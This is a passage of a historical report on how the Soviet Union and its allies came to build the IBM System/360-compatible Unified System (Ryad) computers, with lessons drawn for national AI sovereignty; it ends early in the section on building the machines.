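# Soviet computer cloning and its lessons for national AI sovereignty

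## Soviet computers before 1966 and the ways a computer can be copied

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union stopped relying on its own designs for large general-purpose computers. With its East European allies, it began to build the Unified System (in Russian ES EVM, or Ryad), a family of mainframes, the room-sized computers that governments and big companies then used. They were meant to run programs written for the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced in 1964. Former Soviet computer scientists still dispute whether the switch was a sensible shortcut or the end of a promising national industry.

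Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. They can buy it from abroad, copy it or build their own, and copying is tempting because it looks quick. A country may learn enough from copying to develop the technology independently. It may also end up with engineers whose experience is mainly in copying, and with software that ties it to someone else's next product. The Soviet record is long enough to examine when copying foreign technology strengthens a state's independence and when it weakens it.

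### Terms

For this comparison, AI sovereignty means a state's ability to obtain, run and change the AI it needs without another state being able to stop it. Policy writers often use the term more loosely. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a range of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates a hard meaning, in which every component is domestic, from a soft one, in which the government keeps some control over the foreign suppliers it depends on. Stanford HAI considers the hard version out of reach for most countries and warns that the soft one can create a false sense of security, because the suppliers keep their leverage. The Unified System falls between the two, because factories inside the bloc made the machines but an American company had set the standard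 they followed.

In this report, compute means the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's behaviour without access to its weights.

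CoCom was the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The lag is the number of years between when a product appears at the technological frontier and when its equivalent appears in a country that is behind. Absorption is a country's ability to understand, produce, spread and improve technology obtained from abroad.

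### Four levels of copying

Engineers can copy a computer's general idea, its architecture, its circuits or its manufacturing process. Each kind of copying requires different knowledge and has different benefits. A payroll program that adds a bonus to a worker's wage can illustrate the differences.

To copy the general idea of a computer, engineers need to know that an electronic machine can store instructions and numbers in the same memory and carry out the instructions on the numbers. A journal article can explain this. In 1947 and 1948 a Soviet mathematical journal printed translations of several American articles on the subject, but the historian Prokhorov (2023), in *Основополагающий вклад Академии наук СССР в становление компьютерных наук и компьютерных технологий*, stresses how little detail they contained. Sergei Lebedev, soon to be the leading Soviet designer, complained that articles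 about particular machines read like advertising and left out how the machines worked. Engineers who copy at this level have to design the rest themselves. They gain design skills and a machine of their own, but it cannot run foreign programs.

The architecture is the set of instructions, data formats and connections that a program relies on, whatever circuits carry them out. *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, by the machine's designers, Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), describes it as the machine "as seen by the programmer". The copier must know which pattern of bits means "add", where the wage and the bonus may lie in memory, how the machine represents a negative number, and what it does when the total is too big to fit. A manufacturer has to print nearly all of this in its manuals so that its customers can write programs. The copier can then build a machine that behaves like the original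 and runs its software, but with different circuits and parts, which can be entirely the copier's own work. This is called functional duplication, and it lets the copier use the programs that other people have written for the original.

IBM used something close to functional duplication among its own computers. As Amdahl and colleagues explain, the smallest System/360 model moved data through its processor eight bits at a time, and the largest moved 64. The small machine therefore processed a 32-bit wage in four pieces and the large one processed it whole, but a payroll program produced the same total on both. Five of the six original models achieved this compatibility with microcode, the built-in low-level steps a processor follows to carry out each instruction. *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode* (2022) traces the technique to Maurice Wilkes, who suggested in 1951 that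 designers could replace much of a processor's control wiring with a small program in a special memory.

Copying circuits means reproducing the adder itself. The copier needs drawings or an original to take apart, and must trace every connection and get the timing of the signals right. This gives the copier a working design without the labour of creating one. But the original engineers chose their circuit to suit their own transistors. If the copier's transistors switch more slowly, a signal arrives late and the wage comes out wrong. The copier can also trace how the parts connect without ever learning why the engineers connected them that way.

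The manufacturing process is the hardest of the four to obtain. It includes the materials, machine tools, tests and working practices a factory needs to make thousands of adders that all work, at a price a payroll office can afford. Drawings record little of this process. A country that masters it can make computers in large numbers, repair them and alter them as its needs change.

A state can have one of these levels without another. Goodman's survey *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) distinguishes a product from a technology. Technology is the know-how for defining, designing, building, maintaining and using a product, so a country can acquire a product without acquiring the technology. Downloaded model weights are a product in this sense, and the skill of training the model is technology. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) applied much the same test to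 the Unified System before any of its machines had reached customers. It concluded that copying IBM might have eased the design problems, "but the production technology is still missing".

### The machines and their makers

Soviet computing began with two rival organisations, neither of which planned to build an electronic computer. In 1948 the government founded the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Engineering within the Academy of Sciences, and a design bureau, SKB-245, within the ministry for machine-building and instruments. The institute's director preferred specialised mechanical calculators, and SKB-245 intended to make punched-card tabulators. Prokhorov thinks the government deliberately set up two centres, since Stalin believed that competition sped up technical progress.

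The first machines came instead from two small groups working on their own initiative. Isaak Brook built the M-1 at the Academy's Energy Institute in Moscow. Lebedev, an electrical engineer who had spent his career on power networks, built the MESM near Kiev. Both groups were short of money. In July 1949 the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, who was responsible for calculations for the nuclear and rocket programmes, told a meeting of Academy officials that the new institute should drop mechanical machines altogether. Nobody supported him, but the meeting did give him a department for fast digital machines, and within about half a year the funding had improved. Early in 1952 the M-1 was doing calculations for uranium enrichment.

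According to *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010), a history by an engineer who knew Lebedev, the MESM had about 6,000 vacuum tubes and barely fitted into one wing of a war-damaged monastery building. It ran in 1951, which by Goodman's dates was two years after the British EDSAC, the first computer of its type, and one year after the American SEAC and BINAC. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production, with SKB-245's Strela. That same year Lebedev, by then at the Academy institute in Moscow, had his own large machine, the BESM-1.

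The two rivals then designed the M-20 together, and production began in 1958. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *M-20 Computer* gives its speed as 20,000 instructions a second and its memory as 4,096 words of 45 bits, or about 23 kilobytes. The machine fetched each instruction while the arithmetic unit worked on the previous one. It still used tubes, and a transistor version, the M-220, did not appear until late 1964.

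By then the Ministry of the Radio Industry, one of the big defence ministries, controlled most computer work. Its plant in Minsk made the most common Soviet machines. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Minsk Family of Computers* attributes the plant's success to having designers and production engineers in one enterprise, which was unique in the Soviet industry and meant that a finished design sometimes reached full production within one to three months. Elsewhere, the CIA found, a research institute designed a machine, a government committee accepted it, and the ministry handed it to a factory that had not been systematically involved in the design. The tube-based Minsk-1 came out in 1960, the transistorised Minsk-2 in 1963, and the Minsk-22, a version with punched-card equipment and a printer that could print text, in 1965.

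Another Radio Industry plant, in Penza, made the Ural machines. In 1965 it began producing the three models of the Ural-10 series, the first Soviet attempt at a compatible family, meaning computers of different power that can run the same programs unchanged. The Ural-10 machines were hard to program and badly suited to office work. Goodman suspects that they were based on IBM's older 1400 series, even though they appeared at the same time as the System/360. A third organization, the instrument ministry Minpribor, wanted computers for factory automation and started its own family, the ASVT, in 1966–67.

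Lebedev's institute finished designing the BESM-6 in 1965. This scientific computer did about a million operations a second, and its builders' successors later produced the Elbrus line.

The number of these machines is uncertain. Goodman estimated that perhaps 3,000 M-20s and M-220s were built over about 15 years, or some 200 a year, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, or at least 3,500 a year. But the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's M-20 page lists only 20 of the original model, and its biography of the M-220's designer, *Veniamin Stepanovich Antonov*, gives about 500 for the M-220 and its variants. The museum has two totals for the Minsk-22, the higher one in *Digital Electronic Computer 'MINSK-22'*.

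| Machine | Goodman | CIA, to end of 1970 | Russian Virtual Computer Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strela | no figure | 15 | 7 |
| M-20 | about 3,000, with M-220 | 80 | 20 |
| M-220 and variants | included above | 120 | about 500 |
| Ural-10 series | probably under 1,000 | 530 | no figure |
| Minsk-22 | no figure | 310 | 734 or 953 |
| BESM-6 | over 150 by 1977 | 32 | no figure |

The CIA worked from scattered production reports and known installations, and comparison with the museum's figures suggests that it missed many machines. Goodman's figure of 3,000 looks far too high, since it is nearly six times the museum's total. If so, the gap with IBM was wider than he thought. The broad picture holds even if some individual figures are wrong. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union produced 5,200 digital computers from 1955 to 1969 and the United States produced 90,000, so even double the Soviet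 number would be far below the American one.

Part of the reason was that the Soviet military had other priorities. It knew what its American counterparts were doing with computers, and Goodman argues that it could have had machines better than the M-220 before 1964 if it had pressed for them. The country also had no equivalent of the American firms that already supplied offices with cash registers and punched-card machines, and whose salesmen knew what clerks would tolerate.

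### What the users got

The M-20, Minsk-1, Minsk-2 and BESM-6 could not run the same payroll program because each had its own instructions and stored numbers in words of a different length: 45 bits in the M-20, 31 in the Minsk-1, 37 in the Minsk-2 and 48 in the BESM-6. An enterprise that outgrew its Minsk-1 had to rewrite the program for the Minsk-2, although the same plant had made both. The CIA reported that workers assembled the Ural-2 largely by hand and that no two were exactly alike, so a standard program would run on some and fail on others.

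Memory was scarce everywhere, and a translator for a high-level language, which lets people write something close to ordinary algebra or English, could fill most of it. Many Soviet programmers therefore wrote in their machine's numerical code until the early 1970s. This was manageable for scientists doing short calculations, but not for accountants. The Minsk-22 was a partial exception because its makers supplied 260 standard routines and translators for several languages, including Fortran. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, no other Soviet manufacturer of general-purpose computers provided as much.

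Peripherals (the disks, tapes, printers, terminals and other devices attached to a computer) were worse. They depend on precision mechanics, in which Soviet industry was weak, and the CIA blamed peripherals for most breakdowns. Goodman describes card readers that crushed poor-quality cards, jammed, and were out of action perhaps half the time. Until the middle or late 1960s, many installations had no fast printer that could handle letters as well as digits, which a payroll office needs to print names.

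Manufacturers also provided little service. Factories earned rewards by meeting output targets and had little reason to care what happened after delivery. Customers often installed the machines themselves, found the defects and repaired them with whatever wiring changes seemed to work. After a few years, a computer might no longer run programs from another machine of the same model, so each centre built up its own stock of software.

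The resulting industry served scientists tolerably and hardly anyone else. Of the 1,220 installations the CIA had identified by the end of 1970, 49 per cent were in research institutes and 14 per cent in government administration. Military sites made up 2 per cent, which the CIA's analysts thought was an undercount because of secrecy. The analysts considered the logical design of Soviet computers "rather good" and placed the worst problems in mass production and in what they called mass utilisation: training, installation, maintenance and software. Adopting a foreign architecture could bring in existing programs, but it could not by itself provide reliable tape drives or maintenance staff.

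### How original were they?

The BESM-6 is the best test of Soviet design, and the evidence from it is mixed. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other computer in Soviet serial production. Goodman rates it as comparable in speed to the CDC 3600 from Control Data Corporation, an American maker of fast scientific computers. The same company's CDC 6600, which appeared in 1963–64, was much more powerful. The BESM-6 also seldom ran at full speed. Its memory held 32,768 words (about 192 kilobytes), its tape drives were poor, and it had no magnetic disks when the CIA examined it.

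Admirers of Lebedev's team point to what it achieved with the parts it had. In her introduction to Malinovsky's book, the historian Anne Fitzpatrick writes that Russian and Western historians have judged the early Soviet designs original. She adds that Soviet machines of the 1950s and 1960s were often more efficient at pure calculation than Western ones, because their designers made up for weak components with unusual structures and better algorithms. A Russian Virtual Computer Museum history of military computers similarly argues that poor parts pushed engineers toward unconventional solutions, some of which were better than the conventional ones. Prokhorov calls the work of Brook and Lebedev entirely original and independent.

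Goodman largely disagrees. He grants that Soviet engineers reached some Western ideas on their own, and that it may be unfair to expect wholly different ones. But he finds practically no lasting Soviet contribution to the technology. In his account, Soviet designers preferred proven models and mostly built equivalents of selected Western products, more slowly than the West had built the originals. By 1950 they had a punched-card calculator based on the IBM 604. The BESM-6 shared many features with the British Atlas.

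Some of this disagreement mixes two questions, whether Soviet designs were independent and whether they were new. Lebedev's team worked out the design of the MESM by itself but was still second. The admirers have the better evidence on independence, at least for the early machines. Goodman's case against novelty is strong for computers that civilians used but weaker for military ones, which Soviet writers could not discuss openly until the early 1990s, long after he wrote. The evidence does not support Malinovsky's claim that the post-war Soviet Union was among the world's leaders in computer manufacturing. In the introduction to the same book, Fitzpatrick writes that the industry always lagged behind those of the United States and Europe.

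### What System/360 offered

IBM announced six System/360 models in 1964, the fastest about 50 times as powerful as the slowest. A payroll program written for one model would run on any other that had enough memory and the necessary devices and optional features. Amdahl and colleagues added that the program's logic must not depend on hidden assumptions about the machine's speed. Goodman's example shows how this helps a growing organisation. A small railway yard tracks its wagons on a small computer and a bigger yard uses a bigger one, but both use the same program and the same records.

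The designers also intended System/360 for both science and business. IBM's earlier office machines worked in decimal digits and handled text of any length. Apart from the little-used Minsk-23 of 1966, Soviet computers of the period mostly lacked these features. System/360 had both, as well as the arithmetic that physicists wanted. Its basic unit was the eight-bit byte, which held either one letter or two decimal digits. Six-bit units were more familiar, but business records contained more than twice as much numerical data as text, so storing two digits in each byte saved memory and tape.

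Much of the design concerned parts of the system other than the processor. Amdahl and colleagues wrote that a system should be measured by "answers-per-month, not bits-per-microsecond". The BESM-6 did poorly by that measure. They specified a standard connection between the computer and its disks, tapes and printers, so that customers could combine models and devices freely. Memory ranged from 8 kilobytes on the smallest model to 512 on the largest. The hardware could prevent one program from damaging another's data, and a supervisor program could switch between programs without an operator's help. Most Soviet machines of the time could hold only one program at a time.

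Customers could often keep their old programs too, because with the right microcode a System/360 could run the instructions of an earlier IBM machine. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s, according to Goodman's figures, and the CIA called the programs written for them the world's largest collection. No Soviet computer had anything comparable.

The System/360 family was not quite as universal as IBM had promised. The University of Auckland's history of computing notes that IBM had to add models that were not fully compatible, because a rival could always build a more efficient machine for a particular job. IBM had also planned to replace the System/360 later with a completely different architecture, but its customers had too much software for it to do so. The architecture therefore stayed stable enough for competitors to copy. A firm such as Amdahl Corporation could design its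 own hardware to run IBM's instructions and sell it to IBM's customers, and a foreign state with enough engineers could try the same thing without IBM's permission.

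## 1966–1969: the decision to follow IBM

The Soviet government took years to commit to following IBM. Participants and historians date the decision anywhere from 1964 to December 1969, partly because it was several decisions. Officials first agreed to build a family of compatible computers, then picked a foreign architecture for it, then argued about how to follow that architecture and with whose help. They reopened some of these questions after apparently settling them.

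Accounts of the decision also differ depending on who wrote them. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum has accounts by two men who had wanted IBM's architecture, both written long afterwards. *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* is a memoir by V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, and *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* is by V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who ran the Minsk design team. Malinovsky takes their opponents' side, but he prints two documents from the time, a 1967 letter of protest and the notes that Bashir Rameev, designer of the Ural computers, took at the final meeting. Historians have recently added papers from the government and party archives.

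### A family first, then an architecture

The 1964 date comes from American observers. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that about ten years earlier a very senior Academy official had leaked to the journal a decision to build a family of computers closely patterned on the System/360. The CIA also traced the plan to a reorganisation of the industry in 1964. But Goodman dates the journal's start to 1967, so either the leak reached someone who later worked on the journal or Holland's date is wrong. The Soviet accounts mention no binding decision as early as 1964, so at most someone important already intended to follow IBM.

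The first formal step came in 1966, when the state plan required the Radio Industry ministry to prepare a pilot project for a family of computers called Ryad ("row"), with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second, common components and compatible programming systems. The plan named no foreign model. The wording probably came from M. K. Sulim, the engineer who headed the ministry's computer department.

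The job went to Lebedev's institute. According to Levin, the institute responded with a report of about fifty pages that was sceptical about the System/360's structure and about software compatibility in general. The ministry complained that its authors did not want to build such a family. In *On Several Generations of Large Computers in the USSR and Russia* (2023), Kuzminsky, who writes as a user of these machines, finds the institute's reluctance easy to explain: the first Unified System computers were slower than its own BESM-6, and nobody intended them mainly for science. Rameev's institute in Penza had the closest thing to a Soviet family, but it was busy getting the Ural machines into production. Przhijalkovskiy adds that the Ural models were only partly compatible with one another and that the fastest reached just 100,000 operations a second.

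The two teams best placed to offer a Soviet design had therefore largely left the task to others. In January 1967 a joint commission of the Academy and the State Committee on Science and Technology, under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, recommended the System/360 architecture. The stated purpose was to let Ryad computers use IBM's existing programs, which the commission presumed the country could obtain. Przhijalkovskiy says that nobody proposed an alternative. Malinovsky says that Viktor Glushkov, head of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, dissented because he was happy to learn from abroad but not to copy a whole system that was already several years old. Both accounts can be true, since Glushkov could have objected without proposing another design. His institute had proposed its own computer in 1965, but Levin recalls that Moscow doubted its production experience and that Glushkov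 was preoccupied with automated management systems.

In February the ministry gave the pilot project to Levin's design bureau in Moscow, with six months to finish it. The bureau was to orient its work towards the System/360, though this was not yet mandatory. Sulim and the State Committee were more interested in French companies, because President de Gaulle's independence from Washington seemed likely to make trade easier. The French never produced a usable proposal. By the summer Levin's team had written seven volumes describing four compatible models, the slowest doing 10,000 to 20,000 operations a second and the fastest two million. Dorodnitsyn's commission approved them.

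### The decree of 30 December 1967

Decree No. 1180-420 was secret, and researchers could not read its full text until 2025. In *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) found that it ordered a large expansion of Soviet computing, although many historians have treated it as the order that wound down Soviet computer design.

The decree acknowledged that the country's research base and factories were weak. It set production targets of 432 million roubles for 1968, 563 million for 1969 and 758 million for 1970, rising to 2,100 million for 1975. Factories were to build 4,291 general-purpose and industrial-control computers in the first three years, including the BESM-6 and the Ural and Minsk models. The Radio Industry ministry alone was to build 15 new plants and institutes and modernise 18 others. The decree also called for better paper for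 punched cards and many more programmers.

Its foreign provisions were modest by comparison. It allotted 3–4 million roubles in foreign currency over three years for sample equipment for making integrated circuits and other semiconductors. Officials were to open talks with Western firms about licences for the best peripherals, and with the East European allies about sharing production, mainly of peripherals.

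The decree also ordered the development of Ryad. Przhijalkovskiy says the decree assigned the smallest model to Minsk, the next to Yerevan in Armenia and the two largest to a new Moscow institute, NITsEVT, which absorbed Levin's team. Bodrova and colleagues think this part amounted to cloning the System/360. It may have turned out that way, but Levin remembers that senior officials still disagreed about which design to follow, with some preferring a British or German one. The drafting papers remain closed, so nobody can yet check what the ministers believed they were approving. The decree settled that there would be a family of computers, who would build it and roughly how much they would spend. A few weeks earlier, a deputy minister had announced the project in the press in terms that, according to Goodman, implied it was Soviet rather than shared with the allies.

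### 1968: the allies and the British offer

During 1968 Moscow pressed its allies to join, but they wanted different things. East Germany was already working on its own version of a System/360 and wanted exact compatibility with IBM. Poland preferred to keep its ICL-based computers, and Romania favored French technology.

In August, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia signed a statement of technical principles without East Germany. It called for a structure like that of three families, IBM's System/360, Siemens's 4004 and ICL's System-4, with an "accepted degree" of software compatibility and room for improvements. The allies then agreed on a common list of ordinary instructions, such as those for adding and comparing, which were the same in all three families. They could not agree on the privileged instructions, which only the operating system may use, for example to control devices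 or protect one program from another. Without IBM's version of these, a machine could run many IBM application programs but not IBM's operating systems. A meeting in November also failed to settle the matter.

Malinovsky concludes that every ally except East Germany opposed copying IBM. Przhijalkovskiy remembers that a majority favoured IBM's architecture, while the Czechs held out for the Siemens and ICL privileged instructions and the Hungarians offered a French-derived minicomputer. The August text helps explain why their accounts differ, because it accepted an IBM-like machine but left open how closely it had to match IBM's.

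ICL, Britain's main computer manufacturer, had meanwhile approached the Soviet Union itself, and in April 1968 its head signed a memorandum with the chairman of the State Committee. ICL agreed to provide detailed information about System-4 software and send specialists to help Soviet engineers develop, produce and support their machines. In later talks, which included Rameev and Sulim, it promised complete hardware and software documentation by 1 September 1969 and offered to develop the next generation jointly, hoping to compete with IBM. Rameev imagined one or two Soviet factories making System-4 components while Soviet institutes designed an improved family.

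ICL built System-4, the British alternative to an American machine, under licence from RCA, an American competitor of IBM. Siemens's 4004 had the same origin. Levin later argued that the dispute hardly mattered because the systems were so alike. He was right about ordinary instructions, but the important differences were in the operating systems and in whether the original manufacturer would answer questions.

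### 1969: the last argument

The chief designers of the participating countries first met on 7–9 January 1969 and, in Przhijalkovskiy's account, accepted the System/360 architecture as the basis of the Unified System. They also gave the Soviet Defence Ministry's inspectors final control over the project's development. In April they adopted technical requirements. Malinovsky describes this as a decision, made over the objections of four allies, to match IBM's structure and instructions precisely. By July there was a timetable for seven computers and sixty kinds of peripheral.

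Rameev, now deputy chief designer in charge of software, then reopened the question. In August and September a state commission under Dorodnitsyn inspected the Soviet part of the project, and Rameev proposed switching to the RCA-based systems, because examples were already in the Soviet Union and the Europeans were willing to help. Sulim, by then a deputy minister, supported him. The chief designer, S. A. Krutovskikh, opposed the change, as did the Minsk team and the Institute of Applied Mathematics, the Academy body responsible for much of the software work. The Yerevan institute did not object but warned of long delays.

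Dorodnitsyn told the State Committee that September that the country's stock of software was roughly where America's had been in 1960. A memorandum of 23 October, which Bodrova and Kalinov found in the archives (*On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation*, 2024), partly confirms this. In it, a party official reported that the designers had drawn up the main technical documents and divided the work among the countries, but that software development was going very weakly.

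On 18 December 1969 the Radio Industry minister, V. D. Kalmykov, brought the two sides together. Also present were Keldysh, by then president of the Academy, party officials, and M. E. Rakovsky, a deputy chairman of Gosplan, the state planning committee. Rameev's notes on the meeting are a partisan summary, but Przhijalkovskiy, who was on the other side, confirms the month, most of the participants and the outcome.

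Three courses had been open since 1967, although nobody in Rameev's notes argued for an entirely Soviet architecture.

| | Soviet architecture | Partnership with ICL | IBM's architecture without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No estimate in the notes; all design and software work at home | Foreign currency for licences and a batch of ICL machines | 2,200 person-years to master the operating system; $4–5 million for a comparable IBM machine |
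| Software | A small library that Soviet programmers would have to extend | System-4 software with full documentation | The world's largest collection, without IBM's cooperation |
| Outside help | Little needed or offered | Training, specialists and joint work on the next generation | East Germany, which had only some of the documents |
| Main risk | Users wait years for programs | A delay of one to two years, and dependence on a British firm and on East–West relations | Nobody to ask when something fails, and a design that is always someone else's |

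Sulim estimated that the IBM option would take 2,200 person-years of work, or a little over three years with the 700 workers he thought necessary. Dorodnitsyn said it would take at least four years, and Rakovsky doubted that even four or five would be enough. But Przhijalkovskiy thought DOS, the smaller of IBM's two operating systems, could be working by 1971. He and Krutovskikh estimated that switching to ICL would cause a delay of between one and two years. Przhijalkovskiy argued that engineers had already prepared some 7,000 units of design documentation for the IBM-based machines and would have to start again.

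Lebedev said that IBM's architecture did not suit very fast computers and that Soviet programmers would learn more by working with the British. He also called the System/360 ten years old, though IBM had announced it only five years earlier. Rakovsky favoured ICL even though he expected trouble with East Germany. Keldysh wanted to buy licences and design Soviet machines, because otherwise the country would only repeat what others had done. He then advised leaving ICL until the next generation of machines. Kalmykov listed direct contact with ICL and joint work on future machines as a major advantage, but he ended the discussion by ruling ICL out and telling his staff to ask the East Germans for more help.

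| Who | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lebedev | Unenthusiastic about the System/360 in 1966; for ICL in 1969 | Levin's memoir of the institute's report; Rameev's notes |
| Rameev | A Soviet architecture in 1967; ICL in 1969 | His 1967 letter; Przhijalkovskiy agrees about 1969 |
| Glushkov | Against exact copying in 1967; not at the 1969 meeting | His 1967 letter and the attendance list, both in Malinovsky |
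| Dorodnitsyn | Chaired the commission that chose IBM in 1967; for ICL in 1969 | Memoirs for 1967; Rameev's notes for 1969 |
| Keldysh | Licences and Soviet designs; ICL only later | Rameev's notes |
| Radio Industry ministry | A compatible family based on foreign experience in 1967; divided in 1969 | Party archives; Rameev's notes |
| Instrument ministry | Its own ASVT family, two models of which used System/360 instructions | Goodman |
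| Gosplan | Rakovsky for ICL | Rameev's notes |

The notes show that both Keldysh and Kalmykov hesitated. They do not support Malinovsky's simpler story, in which IBM's supporters won the two men over and they overruled the country's best scientists. More speakers leaned towards ICL than IBM, but the engineers in charge of the machines mostly wanted to continue the work they had started. Dorodnitsyn changed his mind between 1967 and 1969, and according to Kuzminsky he later chaired the commissions that accepted the finished Unified System computers.

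In the same month, the chief designers approved the technical project, and the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Hungary, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia signed the cooperation agreement that official histories treat as the start of the programme. Sulim left the ministry to run a research institute, and Rameev went to the State Committee.

### Why IBM's supporters thought they were right

Levin's best argument was that Soviet civilian users had done little with their second-generation computers, so a new Soviet architecture would have been based on theory rather than experience, and every institute could have disputed it. Manufacturers in several countries had meanwhile developed similar families of compatible computers, and he saw nothing in Soviet conditions that required a different kind.

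The documents were also unusually easy to find, and Soviet bookshops already sold some of IBM's manuals in translation. The Institute of Applied Mathematics had found that System/360 programs needed between a third and two thirds as much memory as similar programs on the BESM-6 or the Vesna, another large Soviet computer. This was a practical advantage because the Soviet Union was short of computer memory.

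The main reason to follow IBM was software. Levin says that nobody in the Soviet Union was then seriously trying to write a full set of original system software (operating systems, language translators and programs for managing data). This overlooks the Ural family, for which Dorodnitsyn himself had signed an act praising an original operating system. But the Ural family had few users, and a good operating system was no substitute for a library of accounting and planning programs.

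East Germany was already adapting IBM's software and building a medium-sized computer, and it expected to make 200 of them in five years. Goodman thinks it probably had direct or indirect access to American technology through Western Europe. Its progress gave the Soviet designers an experienced partner and a political reason to keep following IBM.

Levin writes that IBM did not mind the copying, because it strengthened IBM's standard against British and German competitors. IBM may have seen it that way, but the claim is hard to believe without documents. Kuzminsky notes that Soviet organisations failed to get a licence for IBM's operating system in 1967, and Malinovsky says that some of the documentation came through industrial espionage.

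### The prediction of permanent lag

Glushkov and Rameev had put the opposing case to the ministry in October 1967. Copying the System/360, they wrote, was "equivalent to manufacturing 1970s computers using the technical standards of the early 1960s". It would waste what Soviet designers had learned, make it harder for them to try new principles and eventually bring the country's computer development to an end. They wanted a Soviet architecture that drew on foreign ideas. (The printed letter dates the commission's proposal to 26 October 1967, almost certainly a slip for January.)

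Part of the delay came from copying itself, since work could not start until the original existed. Krutovskikh's own schedule had one of the larger models ready in 1971, seven years after IBM's announcement. To close that gap, Soviet industry would have to develop each later generation faster than IBM did.

The letter's argument about obsolescence was weaker. It treated a 1964 architecture as if it were a set of 1964 components, but the Ryad planners already intended to run the same instructions on newer, integrated circuits. Customers' software also tied IBM to the architecture. Lebedev's doubts about very fast machines were at least debatable, since the top model in Levin's pilot project was supposed to be about four times as fast as the BESM-6.

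### Departmental interests and ignored alternatives

The archives show that the party leadership knew how far behind the country was. In 1967 a group of young developers wrote to the Central Committee that the situation was alarming. The Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use that year and the United States more than 40,000. Keldysh reported that Soviet output was 22 times smaller than American output and total Soviet computing power 65 times lower.

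Specialists gave the Central Committee three options: concentrate entirely on Soviet designs, buy the best foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences complete with documents and software. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, report that officials considered licences the cheapest and fastest option, and that the Radio Industry ministry won them over by promising modern, compatible machines on a single technological base. Two years later the ministry turned down the one large licensing offer it had and went on copying foreign machines.

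Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, blame the outcome on departments that put their own interests first and on a government that did not grasp how much the computer industry mattered. They conclude that the authorities ignored alternatives proposed by leading scientists. Bodrova and colleagues (2026) add that money was moving to the new oil and gas fields of western Siberia and Mangyshlak, and that officials trusted the old method of buying foreign models and copying them. They present the oil and gas explanation as their own interpretation. It fits the timing of the cuts, since by June 1969 funding for the 1967 programme had fallen to little more than a third of what the government had promised.

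The finding about departments is well supported, but departmental interests did not all favour IBM. Levin describes plant directors who each wanted to keep their own second-generation computer. The Minsk plant wanted its own line of small and medium machines, while the military and the Moscow scientists insisted on bigger ones. A Soviet standard would have meant favouring one rival over the others. IBM's architecture belonged to none of them, which probably made it more appealing to a ministry that had to make them work together.

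"Ignored" is too strong a word for the British option, which the minister, the Academy's president and Gosplan all discussed at length. It better describes the 1967 letter, which seems to have changed nothing. Bodrova and Kalinov themselves, in their 2024 article, agree with historians who reject the charge that the leadership failed to understand computers. The government seems to have understood the problem well enough to order a huge programme, but then prioritised other things when the money was due.

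### What was sound at the time

The Soviet Union had strong reasons to build a compatible family of computers and to use foreign software. Soviet programs could not move between machines, and even Dorodnitsyn, who eventually opposed copying IBM, thought the country's software was nine years behind. IBM's architecture had published manuals and was an obvious commercial success, so it was a reasonable choice in January 1967.

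The confidence that IBM's software could be obtained and mastered had much weaker support. By Kalmykov's own account, the ministry had no IBM machines in December 1969 and only part of the documentation. Its most optimistic estimates came from engineers whose work would have been scrapped if the plan changed. Their warning that a change would cause a delay was probably honest, but the ministry was responsible for much of that delay because it had let them design for two years before it finally chose a model.

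ICL had drawbacks. Levin says that the government never provided the foreign currency in time and that political quarrels made any Western partnership unreliable. He adds that ICL and Siemens later fell behind IBM, but that is hindsight. ICL's main attraction was that its staff would have explained how the system worked and why. In Goodman's terms, ICL was offering technology, while copied programs were only a product.

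No speaker in Rameev's notes mentioned the supply of reliable disk drives, printers or integrated circuits. The 1967 decree had covered all of these, but by the end of 1969 its budget was shrinking, and the argument had narrowed to whose instructions and operating system the new machines should use.

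## 1969–1980: building the IBM-compatible machines

Kalmykov's ruling left the engineers of the Unified System with IBM's published manuals and only part of its other documentation. They had to use these to build machines that would run IBM's programs on parts IBM had never used.

According to Przhijalkovskiy's history for the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Rakovsky told the press that the project involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. Goodman counts 70 to 80 research and production organisations. The planning papers that Bodrova and colleagues found give a figure of about 10,000 people for development alone, 6,000 of them in the Soviet Union. Rakovsky's total probably includes the whole workforce of every factory that made a part.

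The Minsk model became the ES-1020, with Bulgarian help, and the Yerevan model became the ES-1030, with Polish help. The Moscow institute's two models became the ES-1050 and the larger ES-1060, though the ES-1060 was postponed to a second series for lack of people and money. A team in Karl-Marx-Stadt in East Germany designed the ES-1040. Hungary contributed the ES-1010 and Czechoslovakia the ES-1021, which could use the same peripherals as the other machines but had little program compatibility with them.

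### From instructions to disk drives

The instruction set was the easiest part to reproduce because IBM's manuals defined it. The CIA's technical study *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that the machines used the same instructions and data formats as the System/360. Soviet designers still had to adapt to IBM's eight-bit byte, after using six-bit characters in the BESM-6 and seven-bit characters in the Minsk-32.

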